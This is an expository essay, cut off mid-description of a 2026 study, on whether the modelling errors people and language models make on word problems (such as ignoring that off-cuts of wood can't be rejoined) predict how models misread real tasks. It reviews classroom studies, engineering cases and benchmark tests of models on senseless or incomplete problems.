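# Do word-problem modelling errors predict how language models misread real tasks?

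## From a situation to a model, and how an essential aspect gets lost

Mathematical modelling is the use of mathematics to answer a question about something outside mathematics, such as how many buses a school should hire for a trip. The modeller describes the situation in equations or other formal terms, solves them, and applies the answer to the original situation. Students practise this mostly through word problems, short texts that describe a situation and ask a question the reader can answer by calculating. Word problems are several thousand years old. *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling* (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010) traces them to classic texts of Egypt, India and China, and notes that the first printed mathematics book, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, mixed merchants' sums with puzzles.

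A modeller can calculate correctly and still go wrong if the equations leave out a feature of the situation that the answer depends on (a dropped aspect). *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) calls this mistake an error of the third kind and defines it as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem".

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use them to solve word problems, write software, draw up plans and carry out tasks through other programs. Do language models drop aspects of a situation as people do? And does a model's record on word problems help predict how it will misread a real task? To answer these questions, we need a fairly exact account of where an aspect can get lost.

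### The modelling cycle

Depaepe, De Corte and Verschaffel (2015), in *Students' Non-realistic Mathematical Modeling as a Drawback of Teachers' Beliefs*, divide modelling into six phases: understanding the situation, constructing a mathematical model, working through the model, interpreting the outcome, evaluating it, and communicating the solution. The phases need not follow a strict order, and a modeller who is unsatisfied with the outcome can repeat them, so researchers call the process a cycle.

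A problem from a 1994 test for Flemish pupils illustrates the cycle. Steve has bought four planks, each 2.5 m long. How many 1 m planks can he get out of them?

Before choosing any mathematics, the reader uses the text to build a situation model, a representation of what is going on. Here the model contains four separate pieces of wood and somebody who wants metre-long boards. Much of the model comes from the reader's own knowledge, including whether two short pieces of wood can become one long piece, which the text doesn't mention.

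Next the reader simplifies the situation, leaving out details such as the price of the wood and the width of the saw blade. The simplified model has four lengths of 2.5 m, each to be divided separately into unbroken lengths of 1 m. Depaepe and colleagues include this step in the next one, as the choice of relevant elements, relations and conditions, but it should be treated separately because many omissions happen here.

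The mathematical model is whatever the solver then works with in place of the situation, such as equations, a program or a formal statement. For the planks it is 4 × ⌊2.5 ÷ 1⌋, where the brackets mean "round down to a whole number". That gives 4 × 2 = 8. In the original situation, this means eight boards and four half-metre off-cuts.

The last step is to check the result against the situation. Each plank yields two metre-long boards, and the half metre left over is too short for another. Jablonski, summarising earlier studies of pupils' modelling, reports that students rarely make this check unprompted.

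A tempting mistake is to add up the wood first, which gives 4 × 2.5 = 10 metres and so ten boards. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a problem that uses the same numbers but where ten is correct. Four containers holding 2.5 litres of water each do fill ten 1-litre bottles, because the leftover half-litres can be poured together, whereas off-cuts of wood usually can't be combined.

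### When leaving something out is a mistake

Every model omits things, so omission by itself cannot be the fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Models in Science* describes a kind of idealisation in which the modeller strips away all properties believed irrelevant to the problem. For example, a classical model of the planets keeps only their positions over time. Philosophers disagree about how far this may go. Some hold that a proper abstraction only leaves out certain features, and that what it does state is true. Others also count as abstractions models that neglect a causally relevant factor and so contain something false. The word "believed" matters for the planks, because a modeller can leave out a property in good faith and be wrong about its relevance.

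A workable test for whether a simplification drops an essential aspect is to put the omitted feature back and see whether the right answer changes. Suppose a carpenter needs 1 m boards and has four 2.5 m planks. Dividing the total length by 1 m gives ten boards, but the half-metre off-cuts can't be rejoined, so the right answer is eight, and the calculation that gave ten dropped an essential aspect. Ignoring the few millimetres of wood lost to the saw at each cut is a legitimate simplification, because each plank has half a metre to spare and the answer stays at eight.

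Whether a feature of the situation is essential depends on the numbers and the question. If *n* planks of length *L* are sawn into boards of length *b*, adding up the wood first gives ⌊*nL* ÷ *b*⌋ boards, while sawing each plank separately gives *n* × ⌊*L* ÷ *b*⌋. The two agree when all the off-cuts together come to less than one board, which includes the case where *L* is an exact multiple of *b* and there are no off-cuts. Four 3 m planks yield twelve 1 m boards on either formula, so a solver who always adds up first gets that problem right, and the habit can't be detected from the answer. If Steve only wanted to know what the wood cost at a price per metre, adding up would be correct for the 2.5 m planks too. The width of the saw cut, ignored so far, matters when someone wants two boards of exactly one metre from a 2 m plank.

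Checking the arithmetic cannot reveal the error, because four times 2.5 is ten. A calculator, a second solver who starts from the same equation, and a machine-checked proof of the solution would all confirm it. These checks compare the result with the mathematical model, but the error is in how the model represents the wood.

Kimball tells of an engineer who met this limit. The engineer brought a statistician a list of nineteen particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7, explained that the measuring method could not register anything smaller, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from such a sample. The statistician, who was busy, handed over a paper on truncated normal distributions. The engineer computed a statistic that fell far outside the paper's key table, then checked the arithmetic and found nothing wrong. Only in a second, longer conversation did it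 emerge that the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid, and that each diameter was a cut-off fixed by the time of a reading, not the size of a sampled particle. The random quantities were the percentages of particles above each cut-off, which call for a different method. If the statistic had fallen inside the table, the engineer would have had no reason to go back to the statistician.

### Standard and problematic problems

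Most school word problems do not test this. In a standard problem, or s-problem, the obvious operations on the given numbers produce the right answer. In a problematic problem, or p-problem, they produce a wrong or senseless answer unless the solver considers the real context. Researchers often use the two in matched pairs. In one s-problem from the Flemish test, Pete invites 8 boys and 4 girls to a party. In the matching p-problem, Carl has 5 friends and Georges has 6, and they invite them all to a joint party. The obvious answer, 11 guests, is correct only if Carl and Georges have no friends in common.

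Real-world knowledge can become relevant at different points in the cycle. In the party problem, the solver needs it at the start, to work out who is coming. In a problem about transporting 450 soldiers in buses that seat 36, the solver needs it only at the end, to round 12.5 up to 13 buses. Pupils do better on problems of the bus type. Verschaffel and colleagues suggest that this may be because real-world knowledge is needed later, though they allow for other explanations.

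A solver can also skip the situation model and choose an operation directly from the numbers and keywords, which researchers call direct translation. Hegarty and colleagues (1995) proposed in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems* that poor solvers do this, while good solvers construct a model of the situation and base their plan on it. They tested this by tracking readers' eye movements over words and numbers and by checking what readers remembered of the problems' meaning and exact wording. Direct translation rarely causes errors on standard problems, but in the most extreme case solvers calculate a captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on board.

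Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models work only by direct translation. On their account, a language model turns the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one and repeats, without ever building a situation model. Their description of the output procedure is accurate, but it leaves open what happens while the probabilities are being computed. A program that emits one token at a time could still represent four separate planks as it does so. Checking whether a given program does this requires first knowing where to look.

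### Three places to look for a language model's model of a situation

The phrase "the language model's own model of the situation" can refer to its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that learning to predict text may lead a language model to form implicit representations of an environment's states and of how actions change them. It cites Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on sequences of Othello moves, in which researchers found signs of such representations. Nobody can read activations directly, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a given fact from them, such as whether the planks are separate objects.

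The phrase can also refer to written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many language models produce before an answer. *Speech World Model* (2025) describes these steps as an explicit run through a series of conceptual states towards a conclusion. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that people can inspect and correct predicted states expressed in ordinary language, which gives written reasoning a practical advantage. However, the text may differ from the activations behind it, so a sentence about off-cuts does not prove that off-cuts influenced the answer.

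It can also refer to a formal product, such as a program, a set of equations or a plan of action. This is the mathematical model in the sense used above, and a computer then runs it. The three can disagree within a single response. For example, a probe might recover from a language model's activations that the planks are separate, and the model might write a sensible remark about waste, but then produce a program that multiplies 4 by 2.5. Evidence about one of the three is therefore weak evidence about the others.

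### Five routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose a solver, human or machine, answers "ten". At least five different histories could lie behind it.

The solver may never have represented the aspect. In that case, the solver thinks the problem is only about ten metres of wood. *The role of understanding in solving word problems* found that many of the errors children made were correct solutions to problems they had misunderstood. The children misunderstood problems more often when the wording was abstract or ambiguous.

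A different solver represents the aspect, but something else outweighs it. This solver registers that the planks are separate, but "4", "2.5" and "how many" influence the answer more. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) suggests how this might look inside a language model. It divides the model's computation on grade-school problems into four stages in successive bands of layers: abstracting the type of problem, planning the operation, binding the numbers to it, and computing. When Qu and Gomes inserted an irrelevant clause, the damage arose only in the planning stage. They traced it to a particular set of attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. Since abstraction comes earlier and was not where the damage arose, this looks more like a sound representation being outweighed than a missing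 one. But the finding may not transfer, because an irrelevant clause can lead the model to use something it should ignore, while the error here is failing to use something it should.

A solver can also understand a situation and still encode it wrongly. Someone who knows that off-cuts are waste may write ⌊4 × 2.5⌋ instead of 4 × ⌊2.5⌋, rounding down after multiplying rather than before. In a real case from Kimball, a geneticist comparing the effects of gamma rays and neutrons knew that gamma rays made up about 7 per cent of the neutron beam, and so reduced each neutron dose *w* to 0.93*w*. But the mutations on the other side of the equation still included those caused by the gamma rays. The correct model had a separate term for each kind of radiation, *a* + *b*₁(0.07*w*) + *b*₂(0.93*w*), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the effects per unit of gamma and neutron dose.

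Sometimes the solver never obtained the information. If Steve plans to join the half-metre pieces with a batten, ten may be a good answer, and only Steve can say whether he does. Kimball describes a researcher who telephoned a statistician to ask how to compare two correlations. The statistician gave him a standard method that assumes the two are independent. But the researcher had correlated *x* with *z* and *y* with *z* in the same observations, so the correlations were not independent. The statistician learned this by chance when the two met at a seminar. Kimball blames most errors of the third kind on such poor communication, and thinking more carefully about the question as asked would not have prevented this one.

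Finally, the solver may notice the difficulty but still follow a convention about what answer the questioner wants. *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, by De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, lists rules that pupils seem to absorb at school, including that every problem is solvable and that the answer comes from calculating with the given numbers, almost certainly all of them. One 13-year-old told an interviewer that she knew all the real-world points but would never think to include them in a maths problem. De Corte and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence for the rules, and they add that a written test may hide a pupil's doubts. Strohmaier and colleagues suspect a similar influence on language models, because the usual collections of word problems are mostly standard problems with one numerical answer, and very few reward refusing to answer.

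The same five histories can lie behind a wrong answer that involves no calculation, such as advice to walk to a nearby car wash, which leaves the car at home. Counting wrong answers does not show which history led to them. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that language models did badly on its text-only spatial puzzles. Native speakers of eight languages, at least three for each, tried a sample of the same puzzles without scratch paper, and in every language they scored zero on the puzzles that require a change of reference frame. The paper attributes the zero scores to the text-only presentation and the load on working memory. The groups were tiny, and people and machines can fail at the same item for different reasons, but the models' low scores alone do not establish that they cannot represent space.

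Further checks can narrow down how the aspect was lost. A researcher can check the equation for an encoding error, supply a missing fact, or tell the solver that realistic answers count. The researcher can also ask whether two half-metre off-cuts make a metre board. A "no" shows that the solver had this knowledge, but not that it was active while the solver worked on the problem, because the question itself brings the aspect up.

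### What it would mean for word problems to predict real failures

The claim that word-problem failures predict failures on real tasks can mean that language models that fail more on word problems also fail more on real tasks. Someone choosing between two language models could use this correlation without knowing why it holds. But it may hold only because some language models are better at most things. In that case, a test of translation or chess might predict failures on real tasks just as well, and we would learn nothing from the correlation about dropped aspects.

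A more specific claim is that language models miss the same kind of aspect in word problems and in real tasks. A model that treats planks as a continuous quantity might also split a piano between two van loads when planning a house move. This can be true even where scores on the two do not correlate. If all models overlook indivisibility about equally often, their scores will not differ enough on this point to produce a correlation, but a user who has seen the planks answer can still check the moving plan for the same error.

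The hardest claim to support is that the same mechanism produces both failures. Supporting it requires changing the suspected component and checking whether both failures change. Qu and Gomes have done something like this for irrelevant clauses in school problems. The remaining step is to intervene on the same attention heads while the language model works on a real task. Even if the mechanism is shared, scores on word problems and real tasks may not move together, because real work often supplies corrections that a test lacks. For example, anyone who saws the planks will see four off-cuts. Conversely, the model can miss the same kind of aspect for unrelated reasons. It might follow a convention about school answers in the word problem and lack a fact that nobody supplied in the real task. An instruction to be realistic might then fix the first failure but not the second.

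## Experiments on people who solve word problems

Researchers spent decades observing people leave out aspects of word problems before anyone gave such problems to a language model. Telling solvers to be realistic mostly had disappointing results, but changing the task helped more.

### The captain, the buses and the matched pairs

In 1980 a research institute for mathematics teaching in Grenoble reported on senseless questions it had set primary pupils. The best known was "There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship ..." About three quarters of 171 children aged roughly seven to nine worked out an age, as did about a third of 118 older children. The result caused an outcry in France, but the Grenoble researchers warned against concluding that pupils ignore what a problem is about. They had given one class of 28 two such problems in turn, and nine children balked at one but answered the other.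 A girl called Anne wrote that nobody could know the captain's age, then multiplied 7 by 4 and gave the teacher's age as 28.

The US national assessment, a test of a sample of American pupils, included a word problem that, unlike the captain problem, has a right answer. 13-year-olds had to work out how many buses an army needs for 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. The division gives 31 with 12 soldiers left over, so the army needs 32 buses. According to results published in 1983, 29 per cent of the pupils chose a wrong procedure and 23 per cent answered 32. The remaining 48 per cent chose a correct procedure but then failed to round, or rounded wrongly.

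Greer (1993) in Northern Ireland and Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure (1994) in Flanders made the comparison systematic by pairing each standard problem with a matching problematic one. Greer's pupils were 13 or 14 years old and the Flemish ones 10 or 11, and both groups took the test on paper in an ordinary mathematics lesson. The scoring was generous enough that an answer of "ten" to the planks problem still counted as realistic if the pupil added that Steve would have a hard time joining the leftover pieces.

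Even so, De Corte and colleagues report that only 17 per cent of the Flemish pupils' reactions to the ten problematic problems were realistic. Pupils did far better on the two problems that involve interpreting a remainder, with 59 per cent realistic reactions to sharing 18 balloons among four grandchildren and 49 per cent to the buses problem. The other eight ranged from 0 to 17 per cent, averaging about 8 per cent. In one of these, a runner's best time for 100 m is 17 seconds, and the obvious calculation is right only if the runner can keep up that pace for a whole kilometre. In another, somebody ties 1.5 m pieces of rope together to span 12 m, and the obvious answer of eight pieces leaves no rope for the knots.

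Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since Verschaffel and colleagues put the success rate on the standard problems paired with these close to 100 per cent. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *When a half and a half are not a whole*, gives 84 per cent for the Flemish study, but either figure is far above the success rate on the problems discussed here.

Researchers in Germany, Switzerland, Hungary, Japan, China and Venezuela found similar results, although in several cases they had predicted that their own pupils would do better. Adults do somewhat better, but when 332 trainee primary teachers in Flanders tried seven of the problems, only 48 per cent of their answers were realistic. When the trainees then marked pupils' work, they accepted unrealistic answers as correct more often (56 per cent of cases) than realistic ones (47 per cent).

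### Did they miss it, or leave it out on purpose?

The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld called this behaviour the suspension of sense-making. People who know how ropes and buses work stop using that knowledge when they do school mathematics. The term covers two different explanations. Pupils may rely on direct translation and never build a situation model, or they may build one, notice the difficulty and ignore it because they are rewarded at school for giving a number.

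There is good evidence that people sometimes choose an operation without thinking through the situation a word problem describes. Some problems contain a cue word that suggests the wrong operation, such as "more" in a problem that calls for subtraction. According to *Pedagoška vizija / A Pedagogical Vision*, the most common error on these problems is to carry out the operation the cue word suggests. *I added the numbers, it's math!* (Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss, 2018) transcribes an interview with a child who had taken a test of senseless problems. The child reported adding the numbers without really thinking, but saw the point as soon as the researcher read the problem aloud.

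Other pupils did notice the difficulty. One pupil in a Swiss study thought about it and then calculated as usual, explaining, "I've got to have a solution, haven't I?" In a Swedish study, groups of 10- to 12-year-olds discussed how far apart two children live if one lives 500 m from school and the other 300 m. Most answered that it depends. The group of high achievers in mathematics also realised that several answers were possible, but insisted on giving only one.

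Another possibility is that pupils lack the knowledge. De Corte, Verschaffel and Lasure tested this in 1995 by interviewing thirty pupils, the fifteen who had answered most realistically and the fifteen who had answered least realistically. The interviewer showed each pupil a realistic answer, supposedly from a classmate, asked which answer was better, and then gave stronger help, such as a suggestion to draw the situation. Realistic answers rose to 57 per cent. Fitzpatrick compares this with 16 per cent in the original larger group, but a fairer baseline is about 24 per cent, the average for the thirty pupils interviewed (39 per cent in one half and 8 in the other). The rise is still large, and it shows that many of these children had the knowledge but had not used it. But almost half the answers stayed unrealistic even after pupils had seen a better one, and for those the study cannot rule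 out ignorance.

*Do students attend to representational illustrations of non-standard mathematical word problems* (Dewolf, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2014) gives the nearest thing to an estimate of how often people notice a conflict with the real situation and set it aside. Thirty students in higher education solved eight problematic problems, then reported on a questionnaire whether they had hesitated over each one and why. They reported hesitating over 61.9 per cent of their unrealistic answers, and in 44.9 per cent of those cases they gave a realistic reason. Multiplying these figures shows that about 28 per cent of the unrealistic answers came with a reported doubt about the real situation. In a second experiment with 142 students, the corresponding figures were 34.3 and 59.9 per cent, which gives about 21 per cent.

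So students consciously setting aside their doubts may account for about a quarter of these failures. This figure is rough, because the questionnaire showed students the problems a second time, which may have raised new doubts, and other students may have forgotten their doubts or not reported them.

The same experiments tested whether people fail because they imagine the situation in too little detail. Dewolf and colleagues put an illustration of the scene beside each problem and tracked the students' eyes. Only 0.9 per cent of all fixations were on the illustrations. In the second experiment, every student had to look at a picture for five seconds before the text appeared. Pictures of the scene made no difference compared with unrelated drawings. However, they showed only the general scene and not the complication, so a student could study the picture of the two poles and still not think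 of knots.

Researchers sometimes score an answer as thoughtless when the pupil has reasoned sensibly. In a German study by Selter, a boy called Boris worked out how many 40-seat buses 820 football supporters need, and wrote 20½. In an interview he explained that he meant twenty full buses and one half full, so 21. Carotenuto, Di Martino and Lemmi (2021) argue in *Students' suspension of sense making in problem solving* that pupils do not suspend sense-making, but apply it to what the questioner seems to want. They also criticise the planks problem as unrealistic, since nobody who needs 1 m boards would buy 2.5 m planks. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the problem about 1,128 soldiers.

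### Warnings, lessons and a telephone call

If pupils are only following a convention, they should stop following it when the setting changes. The table shows the share of sensible answers in five comparisons. In the Berlin row, a response counts as sensible if the pupil did not calculate an answer to a senseless problem.

| Change | Who took part | Without the change | With the change | Reported by |
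|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that some problems may be unsolvable | Japanese fifth-graders | 15% | 20% | Verschaffel and colleagues |
| Questions about the real situation, in place of a general warning | Chinese fourth- and fifth-graders | 21% | 28% | Verschaffel and colleagues |
| Language lesson in place of mathematics lesson | Pupils in Berlin | 43% | 53% | Molina and colleagues |
| Picture of the scene in place of an unrelated one | Belgian university students | 53% | 53% | Dewolf and colleagues |
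| Telephone order for minivans in place of a word problem | American sixth-graders | 10% | 80% | Verschaffel and colleagues |

Warnings barely help. De Corte and colleagues infer that pupils believe too strongly that real-world knowledge is irrelevant for a warning to change their minds. But the result fits the other account equally well. A warning that a problem is harder than it looks contains no information about knots, and a solver with no situation model has nothing to check. One Swiss experiment with seventh-graders points the same way. General warnings failed even when pupils were told it was questionable whether some problems could be solved, while a hint inside the individual problem, such as to study the picture carefully, did raise realistic answers.

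The Berlin comparison is too small to be conclusive. It involved one class of 24 in each subject, and the difference of about a third of a standard deviation was not statistically significant.

Taking away the numbers has a larger effect. *Removing opportunities to calculate improves students' performance on subsequent word problems* compared students who explained three ordinary problems with students who explained the same kind of problem without numbers. On average, the first group tried to work out an answer to 2.53 of the three problems and the second to 1.44, a difference of 1.09 standard deviations. This is expected, since the second group had no numbers to calculate with, though one participant made one up. More importantly, practice at explaining situations without calculating helped students on later problems, which suggests that numbers trigger a habit of calculating.

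The telephone experiment by DeFranco and Curcio (1997) produced by far the biggest change. In an interview, twenty sixth-graders were first asked how many buses are needed to carry 328 senior citizens if each bus holds 40. Two answered appropriately. A month later, the same children received a fact sheet about a class party for 32 children and had to order minivans that seat five. They placed the order on a training telephone, without knowing that the researcher was at the other end. Thirteen ordered seven vans. Three more ordered six and explained that a car could take the remaining two children, which is a sensible answer, though most textbooks would not accept it.

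According to Fitzpatrick, the two children who succeeded in the interview succeeded again, so fourteen changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. A result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tries. The cause is less clear, because all the children did the tasks in the same order, the numbers differed, and the fact sheet stated that the law forbade more than five passengers, which was part of what the classroom problem had left to common sense. Fitzpatrick also objects that no group got the fuller description without the telephone call.

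Other studies have varied the description alone, with mixed results. When Fitzpatrick gave sixth-graders word problems with a richer backstory, realistic answers did not increase. In *The effect of word problem formulation on the realistic reactions*, Liptak (2025) tried five wordings of one problem on 336 trainee teachers and found that the degree of personalisation affected how often they answered realistically. Carotenuto and colleagues think the call itself matters most, because a caller cannot order 6.4 minivans and so has to check the answer against reality.

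### What a classroom failure predicts

Children's answers in DeFranco and Curcio's interview would have correctly predicted their minivan orders in six of twenty cases. Two children succeeded at both tasks and four failed both. On this evidence, failing a classroom problem is a weak predictor of how a person handles a practical task.

The evidence is narrow, however, because the bus and minivan problems are both remainder problems. Pupils already handle these best, and a fraction in the answer makes the difficulty visible. No such clue appears when pupils forget to allow for a knot or count the same friends twice, so a child who orders the right number of vans might still cut the rope too short.

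A much larger study found a similar gap between school and work, though in calculation rather than dropped aspects. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, sent undercover buyers to children who sell goods in Indian markets. A buyer might ask for 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15, and pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95 and 98 per cent of 201 children got such transactions right by their second try, but only 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit in a school-style test.

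Skill at school arithmetic did not reliably carry over to market problems either. Schoolchildren in Delhi who did not work in markets beat market children at written division by 56 per cent to 15 per cent. But on a word problem about buying two vegetables, without pen and paper, only 1 per cent of these schoolchildren succeeded at the first attempt, against 36 per cent of the market children. Banerjee and colleagues tried rewards with the schoolchildren and encouragement with the market children, and neither improved performance. The children had learned different methods in different places, and were not holding back what they knew to satisfy a teacher. Scores can therefore fail to carry over even when children are not following a convention about school answers.

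Scores on problematic problems are still informative. Among Fitzpatrick's sixth-graders, general academic ability did not predict who would answer realistically, but realistic answering did predict accuracy on standard problems, independently of the other measures. Both were classroom tests, so this result does not show how the students would act outside the classroom. A language model that fails these problems, as many have, may likewise fail for a reason that would disappear in real work or for one that would persist, and we cannot tell which from its score alone.

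### The Millennium Footbridge

Even professionals can model a practical task incompletely. The firm Arup engineered London's Millennium Footbridge, a shallow suspension bridge across the Thames that opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 2,000 people at a time walked on it that day, and the deck swayed sideways by as much as 7 cm. The bridge closed two days later.

Arup's engineers had allowed for the vertical force of footsteps, as the British design standard required, but their model left out the sideways push of walkers on a deck that is already moving. People push slightly to the left and right with alternate steps. When the deck sways, they adjust their gait to keep their balance, and on average those adjustments push the deck further in the direction it is already going.

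After the closure, Arup tested crowds walking on the bridge and found that the average sideways force from each walker grew in proportion to the deck's sideways speed. In a simplified form, if the structure resists the motion with a force *c* times the speed, and each of *N* walkers adds a force *k* times the speed, the net resistance is *c* − *Nk*. A sway dies out while *N* is below *c* ÷ *k* and grows above that number. On one span the threshold was about 160 people. Engineers still argue over whether the walkers must fall into step with one another for this to happen, but the remedy was the same either way. Arup added dampers, which raise *c*, and the bridge reopened in February 2002.

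In the classroom studies, the researcher knows in advance which aspect is missing and has reason to think that the pupil knows it too. Arup's engineers wanted a realistic answer and had strong incentives to find one, but they did not consider this load. Japanese researchers had described the effect on a crowded footbridge in 1993, but the design standard did not yet include it. Telling the engineers to think about the real situation would probably not have helped, because they were already doing so. They needed to know about this effect or to run a test with a crowd.

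We cannot tell from one famous failure how often trained modellers omit something that matters, because omissions that cause no trouble rarely come to light. The missing sideways push could go unnoticed for so long because the sway dies out on any bridge with fewer than *c* ÷ *k* walkers. Below that threshold, a model without the push gives the right answer, just as adding up the wood does for 3 m planks.

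## Tests of language models on altered and senseless word problems

Language models have attempted many of the problems that the Flemish pupils got wrong. In the most careful test, Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Each model received each problem five times, introduced only by the sentence "You're solving a mathematical word problem", which the researchers chose to match what a pupil in a mathematics lesson would know. Strohmaier read and coded all 7,175 answers by hand, and a second rater coded 8 per cent of them with good agreement.

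Two hundred of the problems came from SVAMP and GSM8K, the collections of school arithmetic problems that AI researchers use most. Another 48 came from research on mathematics education, including 20 from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and 20 rewritten versions of those in case the models' training data included the originals. The remaining 39 were classic problems, such as those about the planks, the rope and the captain's age.

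The weakest model scored 86 per cent on standard problems, and o3 solved all 213 on every attempt. o3 also got every PISA problem right, while 15-year-olds average 41 per cent on them. On the 39 classic problems, the share of acceptable answers was 51 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, 57 for GPT-4o-mini, 72 for GPT-4.1, 79 for o3 and 80 for GPT-5. o3 and GPT-5 differed by one answer out of 195.

### Which problems improved

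Strohmaier and colleagues sorted the problematic word problems into contextual, weird and senseless ones. A contextual problem can be calculated from the given numbers, but the result is wrong unless the solver also uses real-world knowledge, as with the planks. A weird problem has a correct answer but an odd story, such as one about the 27 unicorns left in the world, a third of whom live in the Scottish Highlands. A senseless problem lacks necessary information or describes something impossible, so no calculation can answer it.

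Results improved most on contextual problems, the type that tests for dropped aspects. GPT-3.5-turbo took the real situation into account in 47 per cent of its answers to them, and o3 did so in 85 per cent. Results on the rope problem hardly improved. In 25 attempts across the five models, only one answer, from GPT-5, allowed for the knots.

Performance improved less on senseless problems. All five models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly on problems like the captain's age, where the question plainly has nothing to do with the numbers. When the defect was subtler, newer models sometimes supplied a sensible assumption or adapted the problem, as GPT-5 did in 24 per cent of its answers to senseless problems. But o3 still calculated an answer to 29 per cent of the senseless problems without comment.

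The models usually worked through the weird problems without commenting on the story. That seems fine, since a reader can calculate a third of 27 unicorns without mentioning that unicorns don't exist. Strohmaier and colleagues accept such answers in their scoring, but in their discussion they list weird problems among those where models "fell into the trap" of using only the given information.

These scores are well above the 17 per cent of realistic reactions in the Flemish study, even though the marking was stricter. The Flemish pupils got credit for a calculated answer with a realistic remark attached, but Strohmaier and colleagues code such an answer as "noticed", which does not count as acceptable. But some of the models' success may be recall, because the classic problems have been in print for decades, often with a discussion of the catch, and the researchers wrote new versions only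 of the PISA problems.

The researchers had expected all 100 SVAMP problems to be standard, but when they sorted them, they found that 17 were weird and 9 senseless. Since o3 solved every standard problem, the 8 per cent of its SVAMP answers that were unacceptable must all come from those 26. Scoring models against SVAMP's numerical answers rewards them for producing a number even where no number makes sense.

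### Irrelevant facts and changed numbers

Earlier tests mostly altered standard problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and needs 13 for three fairground rides. The inserted sentence is about her neighbour, who rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. Of the problems that two OpenAI models could solve before, they could still solve no more than 18 per cent with every kind of inserted sentence.

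That measure is strict, because one wrong answer on any variant counts as a failure. When the researchers drew 20 answers to each problem instead of one, at least one was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Telling the models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information also helped.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell for most of the 25 models they tested. When they also added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. They suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

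The first of these findings has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The generated problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained why the change was significant in 4 of those 8. The researchers did not retest the effect of irrelevant clauses, so the larger drop still stands for the models of 2024.

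Training can reduce distraction by irrelevant facts. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on problems with strong distractors helped models even on problems unlike those in the training set. But distraction is a different error from dropping an aspect. The closer precedent is Davis's review, *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that no AI system of the time could reliably solve word problems that need common sense.

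### Problems with a fact removed

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. They focused on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate steps before answering. One such model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote an average of 3,246 tokens for a problem with a missing number, against 1,226 for a complete one. It declined to answer or asked for the missing number in only 16.5 per cent of the incomplete problems. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens for both kinds of problem and declined to answer 46.9 per cent of the incomplete ones.

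Long reasoning did not always make results worse. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined to answer 55.7 per cent of the time, the best result on these problems. Even DeepSeek-R1 usually declined when the defect was obvious. Fan and colleagues built some problems by attaching the wrong question to a story, so that a story about eating cookies ended with a question about how many pencils someone had. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 84.3 per cent of these, and o1 declined 99 per cent.

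The written reasoning shows that DeepSeek-R1 usually detected when a number was missing. In 95.5 per cent of its responses to such problems, it expressed doubt that the problem could be solved, typically by the second step, but still gave an answer. GPT-4o judged which responses expressed doubt, and reasoning models often hedge anyway. But DeepSeek-R1 used words like "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per response on the incomplete problems and about 4 times on complete ones, so the doubt does seem to be linked to the missing number.

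Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found the same pattern. Before further training, the models they tested declined to answer between 18.6 and 41.4 per cent of problems with missing information. Training on such problems raised the figure for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent. But the trained model identified the missing information in 77.8 per cent of cases, so it still sometimes noticed the gap and answered anyway. Gu and colleagues then trained models to state whether a problem was answerable before solving it, and models that detected a gap then almost always declined to answer.

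### Scores in autumn 2026

The newest model in Strohmaier and colleagues' results is GPT-5. The most informative test of newer models is in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems at the end of September 2026. Each pair has a sound version and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading in the sound version agrees with this, but in the impossible version the gauge shows the same end moving down by 2.84 mm. The prompt did not warn of flaws, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

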